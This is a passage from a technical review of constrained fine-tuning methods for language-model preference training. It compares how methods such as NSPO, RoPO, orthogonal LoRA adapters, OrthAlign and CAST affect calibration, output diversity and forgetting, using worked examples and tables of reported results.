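The guarantee is also weaker in practice because NSPO's null space is only approximate, which lets the scores shift a little. If each score moves by at most $\varepsilon$, the odds of A against the other options grow by at most a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$. A's probability can then rise from 0.61 to 0.66 with $\varepsilon=0.1$, or to 0.81 with $\varepsilon=0.5$. NSPO's cutoff does not set $\varepsilon$ directly, because the final shift depends on the size of the update and on how errors build up across layers.

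Plots by Niu and colleagues suggest that these shifts are not negligible. Internal activations on general prompts moved about as much under NSPO as under GRPO with a KL penalty. The plots reduce the activations to two dimensions, so they show distance only roughly, and they don't show how much the output probabilities changed.

A new question gets the same protection only if, at every layer of the model, its inputs are combinations of the recorded ones.

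The format of the protected data could matter as much as its subject. Kim and Kang found that measured confidence depends heavily on the text before an answer, so NSPO's mix of instructions, mathematics and code may offer little protection when a model chooses an answer letter or states a percentage. A developer who wants to preserve calibration should record inputs from prompts like those that will later be used to measure the model's confidence.

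A perfect constraint would also preserve any overconfidence in the starting model. NSPO started from models that had already been post-trained, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that Tan and colleagues found to be poorly calibrated on trivia questions. To keep the base model's better calibration, a developer would have to apply the constraint during supervised tuning as well, or restore the calibration before preference training.

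Preserving variety takes more protected data than preserving calibration on multiple-choice questions. Suppose the protected data include one story that begins with "The", while the model begins 30% of its stories with "Once". An exact constraint keeps the 30% chance of "Once", but it does not protect what comes after "Once", because the recorded story doesn't begin with that word. All the stories beginning with "Once" could then have the same plot. To protect the full range, a developer would have to sample many stories for each prompt and record the inputs from all of them, which would use more directions and leave fewer for preference learning.

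### Evidence on diversity

*Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) found that RoPO increased the diversity of generated text by an average of six points. RoPO also beat DPO by up to 10 points on MT-Bench and 2.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, so it did not gain variety simply by learning less from the preference data. But these results don't show how much of the model's original variety survived, which would require a comparison with the model before preference training.

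The proposed explanation concerns the angles between neurons. By fixing these angles, RoPO keeps a quantity called hyperspherical energy constant:

$$\mathrm{HE}=\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{1}{\|\hat w_i-\hat w_j\|},$$

where $\hat w_i$ is neuron $i$ rescaled to length one. Two neurons at right angles are 1.41 apart, so each of their two terms in the sum is 0.71. At an angle of 10 degrees they are only 0.17 apart, and each term is 5.7. High energy therefore means that many neurons point in similar directions. In a later paper, Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised this energy in the layers they examined, while supervised tuning lowered it.

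Constant energy can't guarantee variety by itself. RoPO also trains the length of each neuron, and multiplying all the lengths in a matrix by 2.5 leaves the energy unchanged. In the output matrix, that scaling would sharpen the model's probabilities, as in the multiple-choice example. RoPO doesn't train the output matrix, so its benefit could depend on which matrices it trains as well as on the rotation.

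Response length could also explain part of the gain. The table shows the later paper's results for Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval 2, with win rates adjusted for length.

| Method | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 2.5% | 790 |
| DPO | 9.7% | 1,347 |
| DPO with LoRA | 6.2% | 962 |
| RoPO | 11.4% | 1,042 |

Long responses tend to repeat words and phrases, so measures that count distinct word sequences usually favour shorter ones. RoPO's responses could score higher for diversity because each one repeats itself less, even if ten responses to the same prompt are still just as similar to each other. In Llama 2 13B, DPO and RoPO responses had nearly the same average length (1,379 and 1,336), so comparing diversity in that model would be more informative.

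Gradient projection is indirectly connected to diversity. If the protected examples are human responses, their average cross-entropy loss equals the entropy of human responses plus the KL divergence from people's responses to the model's, so holding the loss constant also holds the divergence constant. According to the bound by Skobelev and colleagues, the model's collision probability (the chance that two responses match) can differ from people's by at most the square root of the divergence.

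The bound gives some protection for short answers. A divergence of 0.04 limits the difference between two probabilities to 20 percentage points. But a divergence of only 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over a 200-token response. The square root of 2 is more than 1, and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound adds no restriction for long responses.

### Constrained adapters in supervised classification

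Researchers have measured calibration more often in classification, where a model chooses from a few labels and learns with cross-entropy. In *HypeLoRA*, Trojan and Gebala (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on six tasks, using RoBERTa, an older language model. LoRA had lower ECE on four. The improvement was clearest when the model judged whether a passage answers a question, with an ECE of 0.036 for LoRA and 0.072 for full fine-tuning. LoRA did worse when the model classified film reviews as positive or negative, with 0.046 against 0.035.

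Trojan and Gebala also tested a tighter constraint. They used a second network, called a hyper-network, to generate the adapter's matrices $A$ and $B$, but in some runs they froze $A$ at random values and generated only $B$. With $A$ fixed, the sum of any two possible updates is also a possible update, so the updates form a true subspace, unlike in ordinary LoRA.

The table shows averages over three runs. CoLA tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, and its score is a correlation multiplied by 100. SST-2 is the film review task.

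| Adapter | CoLA score | CoLA ECE | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 63.9 | 0.120 | 95.0% | 0.046 |
| Transformer hyper-network, $A$ generated | 64.4 | 0.119 | 94.8% | 0.040 |
| Transformer hyper-network, $A$ frozen | 60.7 | 0.100 | 94.6% | 0.028 |
| Simpler hyper-network, $A$ generated | 63.5 | 0.116 | 94.8% | 0.037 |
| Simpler hyper-network, $A$ frozen | 48.3 | 0.130 | 92.9% | 0.047 |

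Freezing $A$ improved calibration but reduced performance with the transformer hyper-network, and it made both worse with the simpler one. The effect on calibration therefore depends on more than the constraint.

Trojan and Gebala suggest that freezing $A$ limits overfitting by acting as a regulariser. They also found that longer training worsened calibration in every version, even when task scores were still improving. The frozen adapters may therefore have been better calibrated partly because they had learned less. Comparing the versions at equal task scores would help to separate this effect from regularisation. Overfitting to labels is also a different cause of overconfidence from DPO's incentive to exaggerate preferences.

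Other classification results give little reason to expect a low rank to improve calibration much. *1LoRA* (2025) compared full fine-tuning with two very low-rank methods, including rank-1 LoRA, and found that the low-rank methods improved calibration negligibly, if at all.

*Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Steele, 2026) reports a larger difference in confidence on the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Average confidence in the top label was 0.96 after full fine-tuning and 0.76 after rank-4 LoRA. But both methods used the same learning rate, and LoRA usually needs a much higher one, so the adapter may have learned less. Lower confidence also improves calibration only if it matches the model's accuracy more closely.

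Steele's data included 100 human labels for each of about 1,500 sentence pairs. On pairs where people disagreed strongly, the loss rose during LoRA training but fell during full fine-tuning. The loss still rose under LoRA when the model was trained on the full distribution of human labels instead of the majority label. This suggests that a tight rank limit can make it harder to learn how uncertain to be about ambiguous cases, but the result doesn't measure calibration on new questions because these pairs were training examples.

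### Orthogonal adapters and averaged predictions

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Calibrated Adaptation*, combined a constraint on the adapter with Bayesian averaging, and tested the two separately. Their method writes each update as

$$\Delta W=U\Sigma V^\top,$$

where the columns of $U$ have length one and are at right angles to one another, as are the columns of $V$. The set of matrices with such columns is called a Stiefel manifold. $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix that sets the strength of each direction.

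For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, the constraint removes only 136 of 65,536 dimensions. Any matrix of rank 16 or less can still be written in this form, so the constraint excludes no update that ordinary rank-16 LoRA could learn, though it can affect which one training finds.

Bayesian averaging helps further. After finding a good adapter, the researchers estimate how far it could move in each direction while still fitting the training data. They then draw ten nearby adapters and average their predicted probabilities. If one adapter gives an answer a 95% probability and another gives it 55%, the average of the two is 75%, so disagreement between adapters lowers the model's confidence.

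The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on MNLI, another test of whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 89.2% | 0.061 |
| Orthogonal adapter, no averaging | 89.3% | 0.052 |
| Ordinary LoRA with Bayesian averaging | 89.1% | 0.039 |
| Average of five separately trained LoRA models | 89.5% | 0.030 |
| Orthogonal adapter with Bayesian averaging | 89.4% | 0.027 |
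| Orthogonal adapter trained to copy the averaged predictions | – | 0.032 |

Orthogonality alone lowered ECE by 0.009, whereas adding Bayesian averaging lowered it by a further 0.025. Averaging also helped without orthogonality, though less.

The second and last rows are the most useful for judging constraints because both models use one orthogonal adapter and make a single prediction per question. The model trained on the correct labels had an ECE of 0.052, and the model trained on the averaged probabilities had an ECE of 0.032. Calibration was therefore quite different under the same constraint, depending on what the model was trained to predict. This is consistent with the view that DPO harms calibration through its loss, although the experiment did not include preference training.

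Shihab and colleagues also tested their method on news summarization, which is closer to a chatbot's usual work. The full method lowered a measure of calibration error from 0.089 to 0.061. They calculated this error by comparing the model's confidence with its summary's overlap with a reference summary, so the result does not show whether the model became better at judging its own factual accuracy.

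### Constraining training or repairing the model afterwards

A constraint can at best keep the calibration a model already has, but a repair can improve on it, as Xiao and colleagues' repair did. None of the constraints considered here has comparable evidence after preference training.

In the multiple-choice example, dividing the scores by a temperature of 2.5 would restore the original probabilities exactly. Real changes are less uniform, and a temperature fitted on one kind of question may not suit another. Shihab and colleagues tested this by training Llama 2 7B on MNLI and measuring calibration on a similar dataset, SNLI. ECE was 0.098 with ordinary LoRA, 0.087 with the orthogonal adapter alone, 0.064 with LoRA and a fitted temperature, and 0.049 with the full Bayesian method. Fitting a temperature therefore lowered ECE more than the constraint alone did, though the researchers note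 that the temperature needs refitting for each new domain.

Lost variety is harder to repair. Suppose a model gives two equally good story ideas 45% each and a poor one 10%. After preference training, the three have probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%. Raising the temperature to 2 changes these to 68%, 16% and 16%. The second good idea is still far less likely than before training, and the poor idea is more likely. No finite temperature can make the two good ideas equally likely again.

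The linear map that Tan and colleagues used to recover the base model's confidence does not help with variety either, because it does not change the model's responses.

The case for constraints is therefore stronger for variety than for calibration. A null-space constraint or a KL penalty on a broad sample of responses could in principle stop the second good idea from becoming rare. For calibration, developers can correct the model's confidence after training by fitting a temperature. That temperature would also help researchers compare constraints. If it is 1 before preference training and 2.5 after ordinary DPO, a constraint that prevents sharpening should keep it close to 1 for the same gain in preferences.

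## How much preference learning does a constraint give up?

A constraint that slows preference training will tend to look protective because the model changes less, even if it blocks harmful and useful changes equally. To show that it blocks harmful changes more than useful ones, researchers have to compare it with unconstrained training that achieved the same preference gain.

How much unconstrained training forgets can depend heavily on the learning rate and batch size. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a tool-use task with two combinations of these settings. The gentler combination scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on a suite of tests of earlier abilities. If a constrained method beat only the harsher combination, much of its apparent advantage could come from how the baseline was tuned.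 *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) proposes controlling forgetting through the learning rate alone.

### Comparing methods at the same gain

A fair test has four steps:

1. Train each method at several learning rates and constraint strengths, and keep checkpoints along the way.
2. Measure preference gain on new prompts, for example by win rate.
3. Plot that gain against calibration error, factual recall and diversity, with a separate plot for each.
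4. At each level of gain, compare the least damaging run from each method. Choose the runs on validation data and report results on other data, over several random seeds.

Suppose ordinary DPO wins 60% of comparisons and raises expected calibration error by 0.10, while a constrained version wins 54% and raises it by 0.04. If an earlier checkpoint from the ordinary run also wins 54% and raises the error by 0.04, the constraint works no better than stopping ordinary DPO early.

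*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) makes a plot of this kind by varying each method's own controls, such as the learning rate for full fine-tuning and the rank for LoRA. This is still uncommon. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* reviewed 64 papers that propose parameter-efficient methods. Only seven clearly documented choosing each method's learning rate from at least three options using separate validation data, and only nine clearly documented repeated training runs for both the new method and its main baseline.

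The ranking of two methods can depend on how much damage a developer accepts. Joshi and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns to match the predictions of a copy of itself that is given a worked example. The table shows the largest gains on bar exam questions, in percentage points.

| Allowed drop in earlier abilities | Supervised | Self-distillation |
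|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| 3 points | 7.3 | 18.5 |
| No limit | 23.3 | 26.8 |

When damage is limited to two points, the methods produce similar gains. Raising the limit to three points more than doubles the gain from self-distillation but does not increase the gain from supervised tuning. Comparing the methods at only one of these limits would not show how the gains change with the limit.

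Joshi and colleagues found that most of the damage appeared when models had to write a response, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. A plot based on MMLU alone could therefore make every method look safe. They also found that three of their nine measures of earlier abilities were enough to pick the same settings as the full set, because most of the measures fell together. Tuning with only those three would take much less compute, but the nine did not include calibration or diversity, and the experiments did not cover DPO.

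The plots should show behaviour rather than the quantity that a constraint holds fixed. In one comparison in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, a LoRA variant called PiSSA changed hyperspherical energy, which RoPO keeps constant, less than ordinary LoRA did. But PiSSA raised the loss on general text more, by 0.065 compared with 0.049 for LoRA.

### A slower start or a lower ceiling

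A constrained model may lag because it needs more steps, or because the behaviour that people prefer requires a forbidden change. Two small examples show why early progress can't tell these apart. Suppose training starts at $x=y=0$ and a constraint forbids any change to $x$. The preference loss is one of

$$\mathcal{L}_A=\tfrac12(2-x-y)^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_B=\tfrac12\big[(2-x)^2+(2-y)^2\big].$$

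Both losses have the gradient $(-2,-2)$ at the start, so the constraint halves first-order progress on each. With the first loss, changes in $y$ can substitute for changes in $x$. At a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary training closes 90% of the gap in 11 steps and constrained training in 22, and both can eventually reach zero loss. With the second loss, changes in $y$ can't substitute for changes in $x$, so the constrained loss starts at 4 and can never fall below 2.

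The 36% loss of progress in the earlier projection example covers only one step, so it could lead to either outcome. The smaller gains in jailbreak resistance that OGPSA produced in Llama and LoRA's learning gap at low ranks are ambiguous in the same way. To find out, researchers would have to train at more than one learning rate until the preference score levels off. Joshi and colleagues tried a limited version of this by adding a third pass through the data at low learning rates. It helped slightly but did not fully match what higher rates achieved in two passes, and one extra pass is too few to establish a ceiling.

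Longer training can also bring back some of the damage. In the first example, ordinary training ends at $(1,1)$, a distance of 1.41 from the start, while constrained training ends at $(0,2)$, a distance of 2. The constrained model moves further in the permitted direction, so any harm from that direction will be greater. Researchers should measure damage again at the end of the longer run.

### When people prefer what the constraint forbids

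A constraint's limit on preference learning is easiest to predict when the protected examples contain the behaviour that training is meant to change. Suppose a model begins its answer to a protected question with "I think" 60% of the time, and people prefer a direct answer. An exact null-space constraint that covers this prompt keeps the rate at 60%, however long the model trains. A KL penalty allows the rate to change but subtracts from the reward when it does. Reducing "I think" to 10% gives a divergence of 0.55, so the penalty at $\beta=0.1$ is 0.055 units of reward. The model can learn the preference if the change raises the reward by more than that.

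Whether the model should learn to drop the hedge depends on how often it is right, so a developer can't settle the question by choosing a better projection. If the model is right only 60% of the time, the hedge is useful and the constraint prevents overconfidence, but if it is nearly always right, the constraint preserves a needless hedge.

Refusals raise a similar problem. A protected set might include helpful answers about household chemicals, while the preference data reward refusing requests for poisons. The model can keep the helpful answers and learn the refusals if its activations distinguish the two kinds of request. If the activations largely overlap, protecting the helpful answers will make the refusals harder to learn.

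Protecting factual answers can conflict unnecessarily with learning a preferred style. If the protected answer to a question is just "Canberra", its loss rises when the model learns to write "The capital of Australia is Canberra", even though both answers are correct. OGPSA would resist this harmless change. Protecting several phrasings of each answer, or scoring answers by meaning, would come closer to protecting the fact itself.

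### OrthAlign: separate directions for each preference

Preferences can conflict with one another as well as with older abilities. In *OrthAlign* (ICLR 2026), Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to keep successive preferences from interfering with each other. They first train a rank-16 LoRA adapter to make a model harmless, then break its update into rank-one components. Training for helpfulness can then change a layer's output only along directions that the harmlessness update barely uses. A third stage, for truthfulness, follows the same rule.

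Before each new stage, OrthAlign raises the strength of some unused directions to the average of the strong ones and measures how much this lowers the reward on the earlier preference. It then opens as many directions to updates as it can while keeping at least two thirds of that reward.

The table compares OrthAlign with ordinary DPO after all three stages. "Harmless" is the percentage of responses to harmful requests that a safety classifier accepts, "helpful" is a win rate, and "truthful" is a score on TruthfulQA. The UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 datasets supplied the helpfulness and truthfulness pairs.

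| Model and dataset | Harmless, DPO | Harmless, OrthAlign | Helpful, DPO | Helpful, OrthAlign | Truthful, DPO | Truthful, OrthAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, UltraFeedback | 52.7 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 71.6 | 67.0 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3, HelpSteer2 | 51.9 | 91.3 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 66.5 | 67.7 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 27.1 | 78.0 | 72.9 | 75.5 | 66.6 | 65.3 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 39.2 | 88.1 | 73.2 | 67.1 | 66.0 | 65.3 |

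OrthAlign made the models much more harmless in every case. It gave up four to six points of helpfulness with HelpSteer2 and none with UltraFeedback. The conference abstract reports an average overall improvement of 13.96%. But Lin, Xu and colleagues used the same learning rate in every stage and did not plot results across several learning rates. Ordinary DPO with a lower learning rate in the second stage might also have preserved more harmlessness.

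Opening more directions reduced harmlessness. In the stress test, the average reward on harmlessness fell from 3.72 to 2.74 with nine extra directions and to 1.83 with 26. Under the two-thirds rule, this test would stop at 12. When the researchers trained Llama with fixed numbers of directions, harmlessness fell from 93.8% with 12 to 81.3% with 26. The extra directions barely improved helpfulness, which stayed between 63.6% and 65.8% from 14 directions upwards.

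The stress test also shows that orthogonal updates can still interfere. OrthAlign restricts which outputs a later update can change, whereas NSPO restricts which inputs it responds to. Suppose that, for the same prompt, the harmlessness update adds $(3,0)$ to a layer's output and the helpfulness update adds $(0,2)$. The first change is intact, but the next layer receives $(3,2)$, which may lead to a different response. OrthAlign's theorem doesn't rule this out. It assumes that the safety score never curves downwards, which already excludes most of the harm.

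The results also depend on the order of training. Llama trained with DPO on helpfulness alone had a win rate of 77.2%. When OrthAlign trained for helpfulness first and harmlessness second, the final win rate was 61.9% and harmlessness was 92.7%. In the opposite order, the win rate was 71.1% and harmlessness was 88.1%. Each preference scored higher when it was trained last, as one would expect if later training still partly undoes earlier training.

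A layer with 4,096 outputs has room for 256 perpendicular subspaces of 16 directions, so there appears to be plenty of space. The reward tolerance is a tighter limit. If each new stage kept only two thirds of the first preference's remaining reward, 30% would be left after three more stages. Lin, Xu and colleagues tested only three preferences, so nobody knows how close real training would come to this. For a developer who expects to add many preferences, checking every earlier preference after each stage is more important than setting directions aside.

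### When one preference improves another

Full separation assumes that preferences mostly interfere with each other. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on pairs of preferences, one after the other, using ordinary DPO with rank-32 LoRA. The study scored each preference by the share of new response pairs on which the trained model favoured the better response more strongly than the original model did. A score of 50% means no overall change.

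| Dataset | First preference | Second preference | First preference, before stage 2 | First preference, after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful | Harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbose | Coherent | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherent | Verbose | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful | Harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% |
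| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | 82.4% | 84.1% |

The score for the first preference fell in five runs and rose in three. The clearest transfer came in the first stage, where training only on honesty raised the instruction-following score from 50% to 85.8%, higher than the honesty score. A null-space constraint that protected the model's responses to those instructions from the start would have blocked this improvement. In HH-RLHF, however, training only on harmlessness lowered the helpfulness score to 38.1%, so some protection would have been useful.

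A trainer can keep helpful transfer by projecting only when the two gradients conflict. Suppose the preference gradient is $(3,4)$. If the protected loss has gradient $(1,0)$, a preference step also lowers that loss, so the trainer leaves the step unchanged. If the protected gradient is $(-1,0)$, the step would raise the protected loss, so the trainer removes the first component of the preference gradient, leaving $(0,4)$. OGPSA would remove the first component in both cases.

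Even this rule would probably have done little in these experiments, because the two preferences' gradients were almost perpendicular throughout the second stage. The average cosine of the angle between them ranged from −0.007 to 0.028. The shared component was so small that removing it would have reduced a step's first-order progress by less than 0.1%, but would also have removed almost nothing harmful. Helpfulness still fell from 66.1% to 55.4% in one run where the average cosine was −0.007.

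Bhandari and colleagues suggest that indirect drift explains the losses better than direct opposition between gradients. They took only five to eight measurements per run, using one fixed batch for the earlier preference and a single random seed, so they may have missed conflicts on particular pairs. The damage did vary across pairs. In that same run, the quarter of helpfulness pairs that the model had ranked most confidently lost the most, while the least confident quarter barely changed on average.

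The result of a matched-gain test also depends on how gain is measured. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average margin in favour of the more helpful response rose from 0.62 to 1.23, even though the share of pairs in which the model favoured that response fell by ten percentage points. A matched-gain test using average margins would count this as a gain.

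### CAST: choosing where to train

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, restrict which parts of a model can change before deciding how to change them. Their method, CAST, scores each attention head, one of many units that combine information from earlier tokens. The conflict score for head $h$ is

$$C(h)=\frac{1-\cos(g_{\mathrm{safe}},g_{\mathrm{util}})}{2}\;e^{\,\tilde H_{\mathrm{gen}}-\tilde H_{\mathrm{safe}}}.$$

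The first factor is large when the gradients for safety and general ability point in opposite directions. The second compares how much switching off the head affects general tasks and safety tasks, with both effects ranked from 0 to 1. A head with a cosine of −0.2 between its two gradients, a general rank of 0.9 and a safety rank of 0.1 scores 0.6 × 2.23, or about 1.34.

CAST then trains only the quarter of heads with the lowest scores. The table gives average scores after supervised safety training, first for general ability and then for safety. "Projection" here means PCGrad, which projects gradients when they conflict.

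| Heads trained | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1, 67.2 | 76.9, 57.3 | 35.5, 50.1 |
| All | 36.8, 90.6 | 49.9, 88.7 | 26.1, 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8, 94.4 | 70.5, 78.6 | 30.9, 66.1 |
| High-conflict quarter | 56.0, 91.8 | 54.8, 77.3 | 19.3, 70.2 |
| Low-conflict quarter | 61.3, 92.6 | 73.3, 81.5 | 32.5, 65.1 |
| All, with projection | 59.7, 89.8 | 74.1, 77.0 | 38.6, 58.9 |
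| Low-conflict quarter, with projection | 64.8, 89.7 | 74.2, 80.4 | 36.5, 65.4 |

Much of the apparent benefit comes from training fewer heads. On Qwen, training a random quarter of the heads instead of all of them recovered 20.6 points of general ability, and choosing low-conflict heads added another 2.8. But training all heads also made Qwen and Mistral safer than CAST did, so those comparisons don't hold the safety gain equal.

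The projected Llama runs are much closer to a fair test. Training only the low-conflict quarter of heads gave almost the same safety score as training all heads, and preserved 5.1 more points of general ability. A random quarter with projection reached the same safety level with a general score of 60.2, so the choice of heads mattered in this case and can evidently add a benefit beyond that of projection alone.

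Cai and colleagues also report the ratio of general ability lost to safety gained. For Mistral it is 0.41 with all heads and 0.19 with the low-conflict quarter. Such ratios are a poor substitute for comparing losses at matched safety gains, because the last few points of safety may reduce general ability more than the first few. In the earlier averaging example, halving the update without changing its direction would cut the ratio to a third.

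CAST adapts only the query matrices in the attention layers, and its experiments used supervised training rather than DPO. Cai and colleagues note that other layers hold most of a model's parameters and much of its factual knowledge. A developer trying to protect that knowledge would need a conflict map that covers those layers too.

### Measuring side effects on other values

The same problem of unequal gains arises when the side effects are on a model's values instead of its abilities. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, asked models to judge actions in social situations and used the answers to score the models on ten broad values, such as security, power and hedonism. They then tried to change one value and tracked the others.

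Their first measure divides the average shift in another value by the gain on the target. If training raises the target by 0.12 and lowers another value by 0.06, the ratio is −0.5. This puts strong and weak interventions on a common scale, but the ratio becomes unstable when the gain is tiny. With a gain of 0.005, a shift of 0.01 gives a ratio of 2.

The second measure, nVAT, summarises how strongly changes in different values correlate across situations. It uses rank correlations, so halving every shift leaves it unchanged. It therefore measures entanglement rather than the amount of damage, and it counts beneficial and harmful connections alike.

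Chen and Shen trained Qwen3-4B to place less weight on power, using rank-32 LoRA with either DPO or supervised tuning. The table shows some of their checkpoints.

| Method | Training step | Gain on target | nVAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 120 | 0.120 | 0.126 |
| DPO | 240 | 0.125 | 0.131 |
| DPO | 348 | 0.109 | 0.158 |
| Supervised | 120 | 0.029 | 0.112 |
| Supervised | 280 | −0.013 | 0.099 |

The supervised checkpoint at step 280 has the lowest nVAT and counts as efficient in the paper's analysis, but it moved slightly away from its target. A model that learns nothing can easily score well on a measure of side effects. The paper's text also reports larger gains from supervised tuning than its checkpoint figures support.

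The DPO checkpoints are more informative because their gains are similar. Between steps 120 and 348, the gain fell slightly while nVAT rose from 0.126 to 0.158. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise, so this is modest evidence from one run. Still, stopping at step 120 would have given a better result on both measures without constraining the update any further. A new constraint should therefore have to outperform the step-120 checkpoint as well as the final one.
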